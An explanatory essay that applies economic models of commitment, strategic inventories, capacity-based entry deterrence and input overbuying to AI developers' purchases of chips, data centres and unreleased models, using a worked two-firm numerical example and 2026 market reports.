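# Stockpiling compute and AI capability to pre-empt rivals: does the logic of strategic inventories carry over?

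## What an AI developer can stockpile, and what commitment means

Strategic stockpiling means acquiring an input or a product ahead of need to change what competitors do. Economists have studied it mainly in industries with a few large sellers, where each firm's output is big enough to move the market price. The AI industry also has a few large sellers, and they buy far ahead. Much of this spending is on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, September 2026) compares the two developers' total compute commitments.

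Suppose a developer secures far more computing power than it needs this year, and a rival hears of it. The rival might scale back, expecting the developer to flood the market with AI services. It might rush to buy the remaining chips. Or it might ignore the purchase, because the developer can rent out the chips it doesn't need. Which response makes sense depends on how the rival expects the surplus to affect what the developer does later.

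### Commitment

The standard account of such assumptions comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) traced a kind of bargaining power to "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing the lower figure achieves little, since the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. He would walk away instead, so a seller who sees the bet does best to accept $16,000.

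*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes a strategic move as one that influences another person's choice by changing how they expect the mover to behave. A commitment, then, is an early step that changes what the party making it will later want to do, and so changes what rivals expect.

For a step to work as a commitment, the other side has to see it, and it has to be hard to undo. Collins writes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a reversible commitment leaves the game as if the player had never made it. The background paper for Schelling's Nobel prize, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), treats reversibility as a matter of degree, so that commitments that are easy to reverse win only small concessions. This second view suits AI better, because a developer can undo most purchases of compute at some cost.

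Schelling also saw a weakness in commitments that rest on contracts. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If everyone concerned can join the negotiation, the bet changes nothing. Similarly, a rival that needs chips can offer to take over a developer's contract, and if the supplier and the developer both gain from the transfer, the contract does little to bind the developer.

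### Two firms and a price

A small numerical example makes the logic exact. Two firms, A and B, sell the same product. The price equals 30 minus their total sales, and each unit costs 12 to produce. If A sells *a* units and B sells *b*, A's profit is

(30 − *a* − *b* − 12) × *a* = (18 − *a* − *b*) × *a*.

A firm's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what its rival does. A's best response is *a* = 9 − *b*/2, and B's has the same form. Each extra unit one firm sells therefore lowers the other's best response by half a unit.

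Economists call choices that work this way strategic substitutes, meaning that a rival does less when you do more. With strategic complements, a rival does more when you do more. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by the economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, choices are substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers what its competitors earn from being slightly more aggressive themselves, and complements if it raises those earnings. Which case applies can reverse the advice to a firm. The 1983 version of the work (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) showed that firms deliberately underinvest in fixed costs under strategic complements, whereas earlier studies had invariably stressed the use of excess capacity. The running example assumes strategic substitutes. Whether the same is true of competition between AI developers is an open question, and much of the disagreement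 about stockpiles depends on the answer.

If both firms choose at the same time, each must be making its best response to the other. That happens only at 6 units each, because 9 − 6/2 = 6. The price is 18 and each firm earns 36. This is the Cournot outcome, named after the economist who first modelled competition in quantities.

Now suppose A fixes its quantity first and B sees it. A knows that B will respond with 9 − *a*/2, so A's profit becomes (9 − *a*/2) × *a*, which is highest at *a* = 9. B then sells 4.5. In this Stackelberg outcome, the price falls to 16.5, A earns 40.5 and B earns 20.25. A gains only 4.5 from moving first, while B loses 15.75.

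| Case | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (Cournot) | 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| A fixes 9, B believes it (Stackelberg) | 9 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 40.5 | 20.25 |
| A sells 9, B does not believe it | 9 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 18 |
| A cuts back after B has settled on 4.5 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 18.75 | 45.56 | 30.38 |
| Both fix 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A gains only if B believes it will sell 9 units. If B thinks A is bluffing and keeps selling 6, A earns 27, less than the 36 it would earn if both firms sold 6. B has reason to be suspicious, because once B has settled on 4.5, A can raise its profit to 45.56 by cutting its own sales to 6.75. If B can foresee that cut, it will sell more than 4.5. B's best response to 6.75 is 5.625, A's best response to 5.625 is about 6.19, and the revisions continue until both firms are back at 6.

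Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that when a threat or promise is valuable only for its effect on someone else, its maker has no general reason to carry it out once that person has acted. A declared plan to sell 9 units has this problem. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, makes the same point with a game in which one player earns 1 more from the action "up" than from "down", whatever the other player does. Without a commitment, she plays up and earns 1. If she could bind herself to down, the other player would change his reply and she would earn 2. Just saying she will play down doesn't help, because he expects her to back out. For Conitzer, a Stackelberg model needs an absolute commitment that the follower sees before he moves.

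The usual explanation for what could hold A to its 9 units is sunk cost, the part of a cost that the firm cannot recover by resale, return or cancellation. Say A has already produced 9 units for 108, and B has settled on 4.5. If A can return unsold units for a full refund, it does better by cutting back to 6.75, as in the table. If A can recover nothing, the 108 is gone either way, so A sells all 9 units for 148.5 rather than 6.75 units for about 126.6. B can work this out without trusting anything A says.

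How strongly the stock commits its holder therefore depends on its resale value *r*, the amount the holder gets per unit by selling, subletting or returning it. At *r* = 12 the stock does not commit A at all, and at *r* = 0 the whole cost is sunk. Equipment can also commit a firm, much as finished goods can. The Nobel background paper cites models by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit in which a firm commits itself to high output by building an expensive plant with low running costs. The firm can be better off even if its average costs rise, because its competitors become less aggressive.

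The last row of the table shows what can go wrong when both sides commit. If A and B each fix 9 units, expecting the other to give way, the price drops to cost and neither makes a profit. Schelling described a similar problem in which two people bargain by letter, and each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. If both are bound to incompatible offers, there is no sale.

A model in which firms choose quantities is a reasonable place to start, even though AI developers post prices and do not announce quantities, because they have to secure compute well before they sell what it produces. If two sellers of identical goods compete on price and can produce whatever customers order, the price falls to cost and the Cournot outcome disappears. But Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, showed that if firms produce first and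 compete on price once the quantities are public, the result is the Cournot outcome under mild assumptions about demand. A quantity model still leaves out differences in quality between AI models, which matter a good deal to customers.

### Five things called a stockpile

An AI developer can hold several kinds of asset in advance, and they differ in the respects that the example makes important.

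| Stock | Does use exhaust it? | Does one holder's share reduce another's? | Can the holder resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | No, but they wear out and become outdated | Yes, while chips are scarce | Yes, by selling them or renting them out |
| Leased chips | The lease runs down whether or not the chips are busy | Yes, for the length of the lease | Sometimes, by subletting |
| Contracts for future supply | No; the claim lasts until delivery | Yes, if suppliers cannot expand in time | Depends on the terms for transfer and cancellation |
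| Data | No | No, unless the holder has exclusive rights | Often, by licence, and the seller keeps a copy |
| Unreleased models | No, but newer models overtake them | No | Yes, by licence or sale, though the training cost stays spent |

A single company often combines the three forms of compute. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, Meta buys chips directly and owns most of its data centres but is turning more to leasing, the largest technology firms order Nvidia chips years ahead, and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sign deals for reserved capacity. Companies can also resell capacity on chips they own or lease. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how xAI, a developer that is now part of SpaceX, rents out a huge amount of capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Either side can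 end those leases on 90 days' notice, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers' accounts suggest that some startups committed to renting more servers than they turned out to want.

Unlike the stored goods of economic theory, computing time cannot be saved for later. A firm can keep finished products in a warehouse until it chooses to sell them, but a chip that sits idle on Tuesday does not provide two days' worth of computing on Wednesday. Leicht argues in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can build a petroleum reserve or fill a gas reservoir for the winter, but it cannot stockpile tokens, the units of text in which developers measure language model output. Chips are therefore capacity, meaning equipment that yields output over time, rather than inventory.

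The difference weakens the commitment. Firm A in the example had already paid the full 12 for each unit in its store, so selling one cost it nothing more. A developer with idle chips has paid for the chips but still has to pay for the power to run them, and it can decide each month how much to run. Holding the chips makes high output possible and cheaper, but the developer has not yet produced that output.

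A developer can carry computing power forward only by turning it into something that lasts, such as a trained model or machine-generated data. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, keep indefinitely, and anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. A capability stockpile consists of trained models, methods or data that a developer holds but has not released. It is closer to inventory than computing power is, because the developer has already done the work. But a trained model is still not a finished product, because serving it to customers takes more computing time for every answer.

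### Three reasons to hold more than one needs

The most obvious reason for a developer to build up compute is that it expects to use it. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so a growing developer has to buy for future demand. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the think tank IAPS, argues that no company working towards advanced AI has ever had "enough" compute, because developers have used each gain in efficiency to train larger models and serve more users. On that view, most of what looks like surplus compute is capacity the developer will need the following year.

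A firm may also stockpile as insurance, holding more than it expects to use because a shortage would hurt it more than a surplus. Alderson describes how Anthropic, without enough capacity for its busiest hours, made usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more heavily against subscribers' limits, while competitors were ready to take its customers. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports a similar concern among firms that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it. They were finding it harder to get enough for their customers, and some had begun to buy their own chips.

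The remaining motive is to influence rivals. A strategic inventory is stock that a firm holds to affect another firm's decisions, rather than to smooth production or guard against shortage. All three motives can lead to the same purchase order, so outsiders have little evidence of which one is behind it. Schelling conceded that, in bargaining generally, an observer can seldom tell a calculated tactic from an intuitive or accidental one.

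A partial test of why a developer is stockpiling is whether it would still benefit if its rivals never found out. Buying for its own use or as insurance brings the full benefit even in secret, while buying to make rivals retreat works only if they know about it. The test fails for overbuying, where a developer buys more of a scarce input than it would otherwise want so that rivals get less. This deprives a competitor of chips whether or not it knows who has them.

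A developer's motive for buying chips also matters less to rivals than whether it can recover the money. If it buys chips purely for its own use and cannot recover the cost, rivals still have reason to expect high output from it. They have much less reason to expect this if it buys the same chips to intimidate them but can rent them all to someone else next month.

### Four views of the stockpile

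There is an argument for each of the rival's possible replies in the opening case. One is that the rival should retreat, because a developer that has sunk its money into a large stock will sell a lot, and the best response to that is to produce less. A second is that the rival will end up smaller whatever it believes about the developer's plans, because the developer holds chips the rival needed. A third is that the rival will build more, either because falling behind now would do it too much harm or because a competitor's investment raises the return on its own. A fourth is that the stock doesn't commit anyone to anything, since developers buy compute to use it and can rent out, sell or cancel what they turn out not to need.

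## The view that a stock held in advance makes rivals produce less

Economists in the 1980s worked through the argument that a firm's stock of finished goods can make its rivals produce less. Once a firm has paid to make a unit, selling it costs nothing more, while a firm without stock has to pay to make every unit it sells. When the price falls, the firm with stock is therefore slower to cut its sales, even if the two firms have identical factories. A rival that knows this has less to gain from competing for those sales and more reason to produce less. The argument holds up only if storage is cheap, and the strategy is profitable only if few firms use it at once.

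### Why a firm with stock does not give way

*Inventories and Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership in Two-period Cournot Oligopoly* (Mitraille and Moreaux, 2012) sets out the mechanism for any number of firms. Each firm can produce in either of two periods, but the market opens only in the second. At the end of the first period, every firm sees how much the others have stored. Each firm then decides how much to sell, and can produce more if its stock runs out. One more sale costs the firm nothing while it has stock left, and the full unit cost *c* after that.

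In the running example, *c* is 12. Suppose A has *k* units in store. An extra sale earns A the price but lowers the price of everything else A sells, so A's marginal revenue is 30 − 2*a* − *b*. A compares this with the cost of its next unit, so whether it makes the extra sale depends on how much B sells.

| B's sales | What A does | A sells |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18 − 2*k* | Sells its stock and makes more at 12 each | 9 − *b*/2 |
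| Between 18 − 2*k* and 30 − 2*k* | Sells exactly its stock | *k* |
| Above 30 − 2*k* | Leaves part of its stock unsold | 15 − *b*/2 |

On a graph, A's best response to B's sales slopes down, goes flat and then slopes down again. The flat stretch makes the stock a commitment. When A has 9 units in store, the flat stretch covers every level of B's sales from 0 to 12. If B expands from 4.5 units to 6, a firm without stock would cut its sales from 6.75 units to 6, but A still sells 9. A's last unit adds 7.5 to its revenue when B sells 4.5, and 6 when B sells 6. Both amounts are less than the 12 it would cost to make a new unit, but A has already made this one, so selling it for any positive gain in revenue is better than leaving it in the warehouse.

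B can't make A sell less by selling more itself, so B does best to sell 4.5. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, define strategic behaviour as action that changes a firm's own later best response or its rivals'. A's stock changes A's own best response, and B sells less as a result.

A's stock can commit it to selling at most 14 units. If A stored 14, B's best response would be to produce 2, and A's last unit would then add nothing to its revenue. A would leave any units beyond 14 unsold, so B could ignore them.

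### Which firm stores, and why only one

Two 1985 articles introduced this use of inventories. Arvan (1985), in *Some Examples of Dynamic Cournot Duopoly with Inventory*, found that two identical firms could end up unequal, because a small change in a firm's stock can make its profit jump. Some of the examples had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of plans that both firms would stick to. If average costs fell as output grew, one firm could end up supplying the whole market. Ware (1985), in *Inventory holding as a strategic weapon to deter entry*, applied the same effect to a firm trying to keep a newcomer out.

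Saloner's *Cournot duopoly with two production periods* (1987) covers the case in which production costs stay the same and storage is free. The model then has too many equilibria to predict a single outcome. In the running example, there is an equilibrium for every amount from 6 to 9 units that one firm might sell, with the other firm making its best response.

Breitmoser (2010), in *A general model of oligopoly endogenizing Cournot, Bertrand, Stackelberg, and Allaz-Vila*, explains why the intermediate cases can be equilibria. If A makes 7.5 units early and B makes 5.25, A earns about 39.4. A stays at 7.5 because it would earn less by making 7 or 8. If A made 7, B would add to its own output in the second period, and A would earn 38.5. If A made 8, B could not undo the 5.25 units it had already made, and A would earn 38.

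This pattern applies to much more than inventories. Romano and Yildirim (2005), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, analyse games in which players can add to their first move but can't take any of it back. Such a move can commit a player to doing more but not to doing less. For example, each of two donors to a public good would like to commit to a small gift so that the other gives more, but neither can, because a donor who has given a little can always give again.

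*A Two-stage Cournot Duopoly with Inventory Costs* (Matsumura, 2002) shows that a small cost of holding stock removes most of Saloner's equilibria, including the Cournot outcome, and leaves only outcomes of the Stackelberg type. The firm that ends up smaller gains nothing from producing early, so it waits to save the holding cost and becomes the follower. Pal found much the same in 1991 for production costs that fall moderately over time. *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*, by Mujumdar and Pal, summarises the result as one firm producing all its output in the earlier period and the other producing all its output in the later one.

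None of this determines which of two identical firms will lead. Breitmoser suggests that the firms' expectations may come from historical precedent or social norms. An AI developer's large order therefore works partly by making everyone expect that developer to lead. If two developers both believe they are leading, both can end up with a full stock and no profit, as when A and B each fix 9 units.

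### How much storage the leader can afford

Let *h* be the extra cost of having a unit ready early, which might include interest, warehouse rent and wear. If A stores *k* units, B responds with 9 − *k*/2 and the price is 21 − *k*/2. Each stored unit has cost A 12 + *h*, so A's profit is

(9 − *h* − *k*/2) × *k*.

A's best stock is *k* = 9 − *h*, which earns it a profit of (9 − *h*)²/2. With free storage, this is the Stackelberg profit of 40.5. A would earn 36 by storing nothing, so storing is more profitable only while (9 − *h*)² is more than 72, which means *h* must be below about 0.51, or 4.3% of the unit cost.

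| Holding cost *h* | A stores | B sells | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 20.25 |
| 0.25 | 8.75 | 4.63 | 38.3 | 21.4 |
| 0.51 | 8.49 | 4.76 | 36.0 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 32 | 25 |

The limit is this low because A gains at most 4.5 from leading and has to pay the holding cost on almost 9 units. B loses far more than A gains, and a stock would still hurt B even if storage were too expensive to be worthwhile for A. At a holding cost of 1, for example, a stock of 8 units would reduce B's profit by 11 but leave A 4 worse off than if it had stored nothing. A firm would accept that only if it valued its rival's losses for their own sake.

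Mitraille and Moreaux count only interest as a holding cost. On that basis, a firm that pays 8.6% a year for capital could hold finished goods for about six months before it lost the advantage. Idle chips cost more to hold because they also lose value. If a chip loses its value evenly over four years, two idle months use up about 4.2% of its price, almost the whole margin in the example. A developer can avoid this cost by using the chips in the meantime, for instance to train models, but a stockpile of chips kept in storage would be hard to justify as a way to lead.

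The opposite case, in which buying early is cheaper, matters more for AI because it matches recent prices. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that contract prices for conventional memory chips rose by about 90% in one quarter at the start of 2026, and that memory makes up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Rising prices need not favour the firm that stockpiles. Breitmoser shows that if adding capacity later costs more than building it early, and the firms sell nothing in advance, the only equilibrium is the Cournot outcome. Both firms buy early to save money, and neither sees the other's purchase in time to respond, so neither can act as leader.

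| Cost of an early unit compared with a late one | Who produces early | Outcome in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Both | Cournot |
| The same | One or both | Anything from Cournot to Stackelberg |
| Higher by up to 0.51 | One | Close to Stackelberg |
| Higher by more than 0.51 | Neither | Cournot |

So between identical firms, a stock reliably brings leadership only within a narrow range of costs, because the leader needs a rival that chooses to wait, and the rival waits only if waiting is cheaper. By contrast, a developer that could buy chips before the price rise, when its rivals couldn't, has lower costs than they do, which would make it larger in any of these models.

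### When several firms do it

The AI industry has more than two large buyers, and adding firms changes the result. In one of Mitraille and Moreaux's examples, six firms face a price of 2.5 minus total sales, with a unit cost of 1 and a holding cost of 3%, and up to three of them store. Total sales are 1.384, compared with 1.286 if storage were impossible. The market also becomes more concentrated, with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares) rising from 1,666 to 2,076.

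The firms that don't store do sell less, about 0.116 units each, compared with 0.214 if nobody could store. But the firms that store don't gain from it. Mitraille and Moreaux write that firms which store earn more than in the Cournot outcome, yet their own formulas give a different answer here. When three firms store, each of them earns about 0.030, while every firm would earn about 0.046 without storage. Each stores anyway, because if it stopped while the other two carried on, it would earn only 0.026. Customers benefit because they buy more at a lower price.

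The number of firms that store first rises and then falls as the industry grows. With 13 firms, up to five store. With 19, up to three do, and total sales are only 2% higher than they would be without storage. In a large enough industry nobody stores, because a bigger market share no longer makes up for the lower margin.

Firms run into a similar trap if they commit by selling in advance. Allaz and Vila modelled this in 1993, and Breitmoser builds on their work. Suppose A sells *f* units at a fixed price before the market opens. If A later sells more, the resulting fall in price doesn't reduce its revenue from those *f* units. Its marginal revenue is therefore higher by *f*, and its best response becomes 9 + *f*/2 − *b*/2. Forward sales make A more aggressive, much as stock does, even though A has not yet produced anything.

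If only A can sell forward, it sells 4.5 units forward and 9 in total, while B sells 4.5, which is the Stackelberg outcome again. If both can, each sells 3.6 units forward and 7.2 in total. The price falls to 15.6 and each firm earns 25.9, below the 36 that each would earn if neither sold forward. But B can't do better by abstaining alone, because if A sells 3.6 units forward and B sells none, B earns only 23.0. As the number of rounds of forward trading grows, the price falls toward the unit cost.

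Mitraille and Moreaux explain why committing through forward sales leads to such different market shares from committing through stocks. A forward sale removes a customer from the market that all the firms will share later, while a stock binds only the firm that holds it. Similar firms therefore tend to end up with similar shares when they sell forward, whereas storage tends to make one of them larger.

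The closest equivalent in AI is a long contract for computing power or model access at a fixed price. For such contracts to have the Allaz–Vila effect, firms must be able to expand capacity after signing them. Breitmoser finds that if they can't, the effect vanishes and the Cournot outcome returns. So during a chip shortage, advance sales should do less to make developers aggressive than the basic model implies. The effect also depends on how firms compete. Breitmoser cites Mahenc and Salanié's finding that forward trading weakens competition between firms that set prices.

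### From warehouses to data centres

Chips are capacity rather than inventory, so the argument applies to them only if it also holds for capacity. *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (Spence, 1977) argued, before the inventory models appeared, that established firms can deter entry by holding enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable. Some of that capacity may stand idle as long as nobody enters. The capacity deters entry partly because the firm can't reverse the investment.

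As the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain, Spence's account depended on a threat to switch on idle plant if a newcomer arrived, which the established firm would not have wanted to carry out. Dixit took up this problem in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979, published in a journal in 1980). In his model, a firm pays only the running cost of using capacity it already owns, but it must also pay for equipment if it needs more. The established firm therefore uses its capacity after entry only as long as the revenue from an extra sale covers the running cost.

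In the running example, let *w* be the part of the 12 that A pays only when it runs the equipment. If A has capacity for *k* units and B makes its best response, A's last unit adds 21 − 1.5*k* to its revenue. A runs at full capacity only if this is at least *w*. At 9 units it is 7.5, so the capacity commits A as long as running costs are no more than 7.5 of the 12, which means at least 37.5% of the unit cost must be sunk. Being able to rent out idle equipment weakens the commitment in the same way, because a firm that uses the equipment itself gives up the rent.

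By this test, owning chips strongly commits a firm to using them. Matsuoka measures the cost of running AI models in dollars per petabyte of data moved through a chip's memory, because memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text. A new GB300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, costs about $0.174 per petabyte in 2026, including the purchase price. Matsuoka's assumptions imply that running one costs about 15 cents an hour for electricity and 25 cents for other operating expenses. That is roughly $0.025 per petabyte, a seventh of the full cost. Scaled to the running example, *w* would be about 1.7, far below the limit of 7.5, so an owner would keep such chips running even after a steep fall in the price of AI services.

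Capacity is most profitable when it keeps a rival out of the market. Suppose B has to pay a fixed cost of 25 before it can sell anything, perhaps to train a model. If A had made no commitment, B would earn 36 before that cost and would enter. If A has capacity for 9 units, B would earn only 20.25, so it stays out. A then has the market to itself and earns 81, twice what it would earn as the leader of two firms. A gives up nothing by choosing this capacity, since a monopolist would choose 9 units anyway.

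If entry costs less, A has to build more capacity to keep B out. At an entry cost of 16, A needs 10 units, and its profit falls to 80. But at a running cost of 1.7, A would use at most about 12.9 units of capacity if B entered. B could then still earn about 6.6, so if entry costs less than that, no amount of capacity will keep B out. Lecture slides on *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* describe the same three cases: the newcomer would stay away regardless, nothing can stop it, or, between these two, the size of the established firm's investment decides whether it enters.

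Despite Dixit's objection, firms may hold idle capacity in some markets. In the model in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000), the established firm and the newcomer choose capacity one after the other and then compete on price. According to the paper, most earlier work assumed that firms compete in quantities once the newcomer arrives. In this model, the established firm may keep some capacity idle after it has deterred entry. Deterrence works because firms need time to build capacity, as they do with data centres.

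### A forecast of deterrence by old chips

Matsuoka expects something close to Dixit's mechanism to shape the market for computing power. An owner that has already written off its H100s, an older Nvidia chip, has to cover only running costs of about $0.054 per petabyte. A newcomer buying GB300s at 2026 prices has to recover $0.174, or 3.2 times as much. If the owner charges a price between the two, it profits while the newcomer loses money for the life of its hardware.

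Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow to about 1.9 times in 2027, when a more efficient generation of chips arrives. It would then widen to about three times if memory prices return to normal in 2028, or to more than four times if the shortage lasts until 2030. The advantage passes from one established owner to another as they recover the purchase price of successive generations of chips. Matsuoka gives a 25% chance to the scenario that follows most directly from this, in which owners of large fleets set prices for the mass market and AI developers rent from them instead of building their own. Matsuoka gives the same chance to a crash in which demand falls short of expectations and recent buyers suffer large losses.

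These are projections, and their weakest step is the one from low costs to low prices. An owner can afford to charge $0.06 per petabyte but has little reason to when customers would pay $0.17. It would have to expect the lower price to keep newcomers out, and it would need enough chips to serve the customers that price attracts. Otherwise, those it turned away would still pay a newcomer the higher price. By Matsuoka's own account, memory and AI chips were in short supply in mid-2026, and owners were earning money from chips of every age. Deterrence through low prices is more plausible once supply has caught up with demand.

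Old chips are also a poor substitute for new ones for running large models. The open model GLM-5.2, for example, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, which takes roughly ten H100s but only three GB300s. Splitting a model across more chips slows it down, so cheap old fleets have their clearest advantage with smaller models and are less of a threat in the competition over the most capable systems.

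A cheap fleet also might not hold back the rivals an AI developer cares about. In Matsuoka's scenario, the newcomers that lose out are companies trying to build data centres. A competing developer can rent from the established owners, and its costs fall if they charge low prices. The fleet can restrain that developer's sales of AI models only if its owner uses the chips to sell models of its own.

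### What the argument assumes about AI

In the lecture slides *Strategic Investment*, Ellison counts any action with sunk costs and durable effects as an investment of this kind. In the models Ellison describes, the other firm sees the investment before deciding whether to enter. The argument applies to AI only if all three conditions hold and the rival responds by producing less.

Undoing the purchase has to be costly, but it need not be impossible. In the running example, 9 units still commit A as long as it can save or recover no more than 7.5 of the 12 it spent on each. Low running costs easily meet this condition. The view that compute commits nobody depends on a separate question, which is whether chips resell for so much that too little of the purchase price is sunk.

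Rivals also have to know about the stock. Mitraille and Moreaux assume that every firm sees exactly how much the others have stored. They suspect that less precise information would be enough, such as industry reports, mid-year accounts or what sales staff learn from customers, but they leave the proof to later work. A developer's rivals would also need to know what its chips are for, because chips reserved for training do not add to what the developer can sell this year.

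The stock has to last until the competition it is meant to influence. Finished goods in these models keep perfectly for one period. Chips keep working, but their owner may stop wanting to use them. Most data centres have a limited supply of power, and Matsuoka estimates that Nvidia's Rubin generation moves about 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100. If memory prices return to normal, replacing H100s with Rubin chips pays once computing sells for more than about $0.11 per petabyte. An old fleet therefore commits its owner most firmly when the price of computing is low. When that price is high, the owner has reason to replace the fleet with better chips, which increases output but requires a new investment.

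Finally, the rival has to prefer to cut its output. All the results for the running example assume that B cares only about profit and that A's extra sales make B's own less worthwhile. Mujumdar and Pal show how much can depend on the first assumption. In their model, owners decide in advance whether to reward their managers for profit or for revenue, and a manager paid for revenue gives less weight to costs. Suppose B's manager is paid half on profit and half on revenue, and A knows this. B's best response shifts from 9 − *a*/2 to 12 − *a*/2. If A produces early, its best choice is now to store 6 units. B then sells 9, the price is 15, and A earns 18 to B's 27. Producing early still helps A a little, since it would earn only 16 if both firms chose at the same time. But A now sells less than B despite moving first, because paying B's manager partly on revenue gives the manager a reason to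 keep selling.

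## The view that a stockpile works by leaving rivals short

In the inventory models, B can always produce more but chooses not to. A stockpile can also hurt B by using up an input B needs. Secrecy may help A in that case, because B could try to buy first if it heard of the purchase in time. This mechanism works without commitment, but only if the input is scarce and slow to replace.

### Raising a rival's costs

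The first effect of a shortage is usually higher prices. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by making its competitors' inputs more expensive. *Equilibrium strategic overbuying* (Avenel and Christin, 2011) credits Salop and Scheffman's *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) with the first detailed treatment of overbuying. Salop and Scheffman assumed one large firm and a fringe of small competitors with no power over prices, which poorly describes the leading AI developers.

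With two large firms, overbuying can easily lower the buyer's own profit. Suppose A's purchases raise the price of the input, raising A's unit cost by *s* and B's by *t*. In the Cournot outcome, A now sells 6 + (*t* − 2*s*)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number. A therefore gains only if B's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as A's.

| Rise in A's unit cost | Rise in B's unit cost | A sells | B sells | A earns | B earns |
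|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 40.1 | 18.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 49 | 16 |

If both firms buy at the market price, raising that price hurts A as much as it hurts B. A profits if it has already fixed its own price, for example through a long contract, and B has not. This assumes A keeps the input for its own use. If A could resell the input at the higher price, each unit it used would cost it 15 in lost sales, the same amount B pays.

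### Twelve units and two buyers

Now suppose the supply of the input is fixed at 12 units, whatever the price. Each unit costs 12 and makes one unit of output. If A and B take 6 each, the result is again the Cournot outcome. If A takes 9, B gets only 3, but total sales are still 12 and the price is still 18, so the profit on each unit is still 6.

| A's share | B's share | Price | A earns | B earns |
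|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| 9 | 3 | 18 | 54 | 18 |
| 12 | 0 | 18 | 72 | 0 |

By taking 9 units, A earns 18 more than it would with an equal split. This is much more than the 4.5 it gained from Stackelberg leadership, because the price doesn't fall. But B loses 18, so it would pay up to that much to stop A, or 6 extra for each of the 3 disputed units. A would pay no more than that to get them. If the two bid against each other for the whole supply, the input price can climb to 18. Neither firm then earns anything, and the supplier collects the 72 they would have shared.

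NVIDIA's quarterly results fit this picture of a seller collecting most of the gain from scarcity. In the three months to October 25, 2026, the company kept 74.8% of its revenue after the direct cost of what it sold. A developer can profit from leaving rivals short only if something prevents them from outbidding it.

### When the first buyer takes everything

Avenel and Christin remove the bidding war by letting one firm go first. In their model, an established firm offers a supplier a payment for a fixed quantity of input, and the supplier accepts or refuses. A newcomer then makes an offer for what is left. Finally, the two firms choose at the same time how much to sell. Neither gets a refund for unused input. The supplier can't produce beyond a fixed capacity, and it accepts any payment that covers its costs because it has no reason to expect a better one later.

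Avenel and Christin count a purchase as overbuying if the firm buys more from a supplier with limited capacity than it would from one without a limit. In the running example, A as first buyer would take 9 units from an unlimited supplier and B would take 4.5. If only 12 units exist, A takes all 12. Once A has bought at least 6, B will buy whatever A leaves, so total sales and the price are fixed and A earns 6 on every further unit it takes from B, including those beyond 9. Avenel and Christin show that in their model the first buyer always either takes the whole supply or doesn't try to exclude its rival at all.

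| Input available | A buys | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| 15.3 | 15.3 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 41.4 |
| 16 or more | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 40.5 |

The more input there is, the more A has to buy to keep B out, and the lower the price it gets for its output. Above about 15.4 units of input, A earns more by giving up on keeping B out and taking its Stackelberg profit of 40.5. Just below that point, A buys slightly more than it uses and discards the rest, because selling more than 15 units would reduce its revenue. Avenel and Christin follow Salop in calling this warehousing.

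Warehousing is rare in the running example because the input is expensive. Suppose instead that the input is free. If supply is unlimited, A gains nothing from buying first, because B would respond to a large purchase by buying a lot itself. Each would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100. If supply is limited to 25 units, A takes all 25, sells 15 at a price of 15 and throws away the other 10. A earns 225, and customers pay 50% more per unit than they would with unlimited supply.

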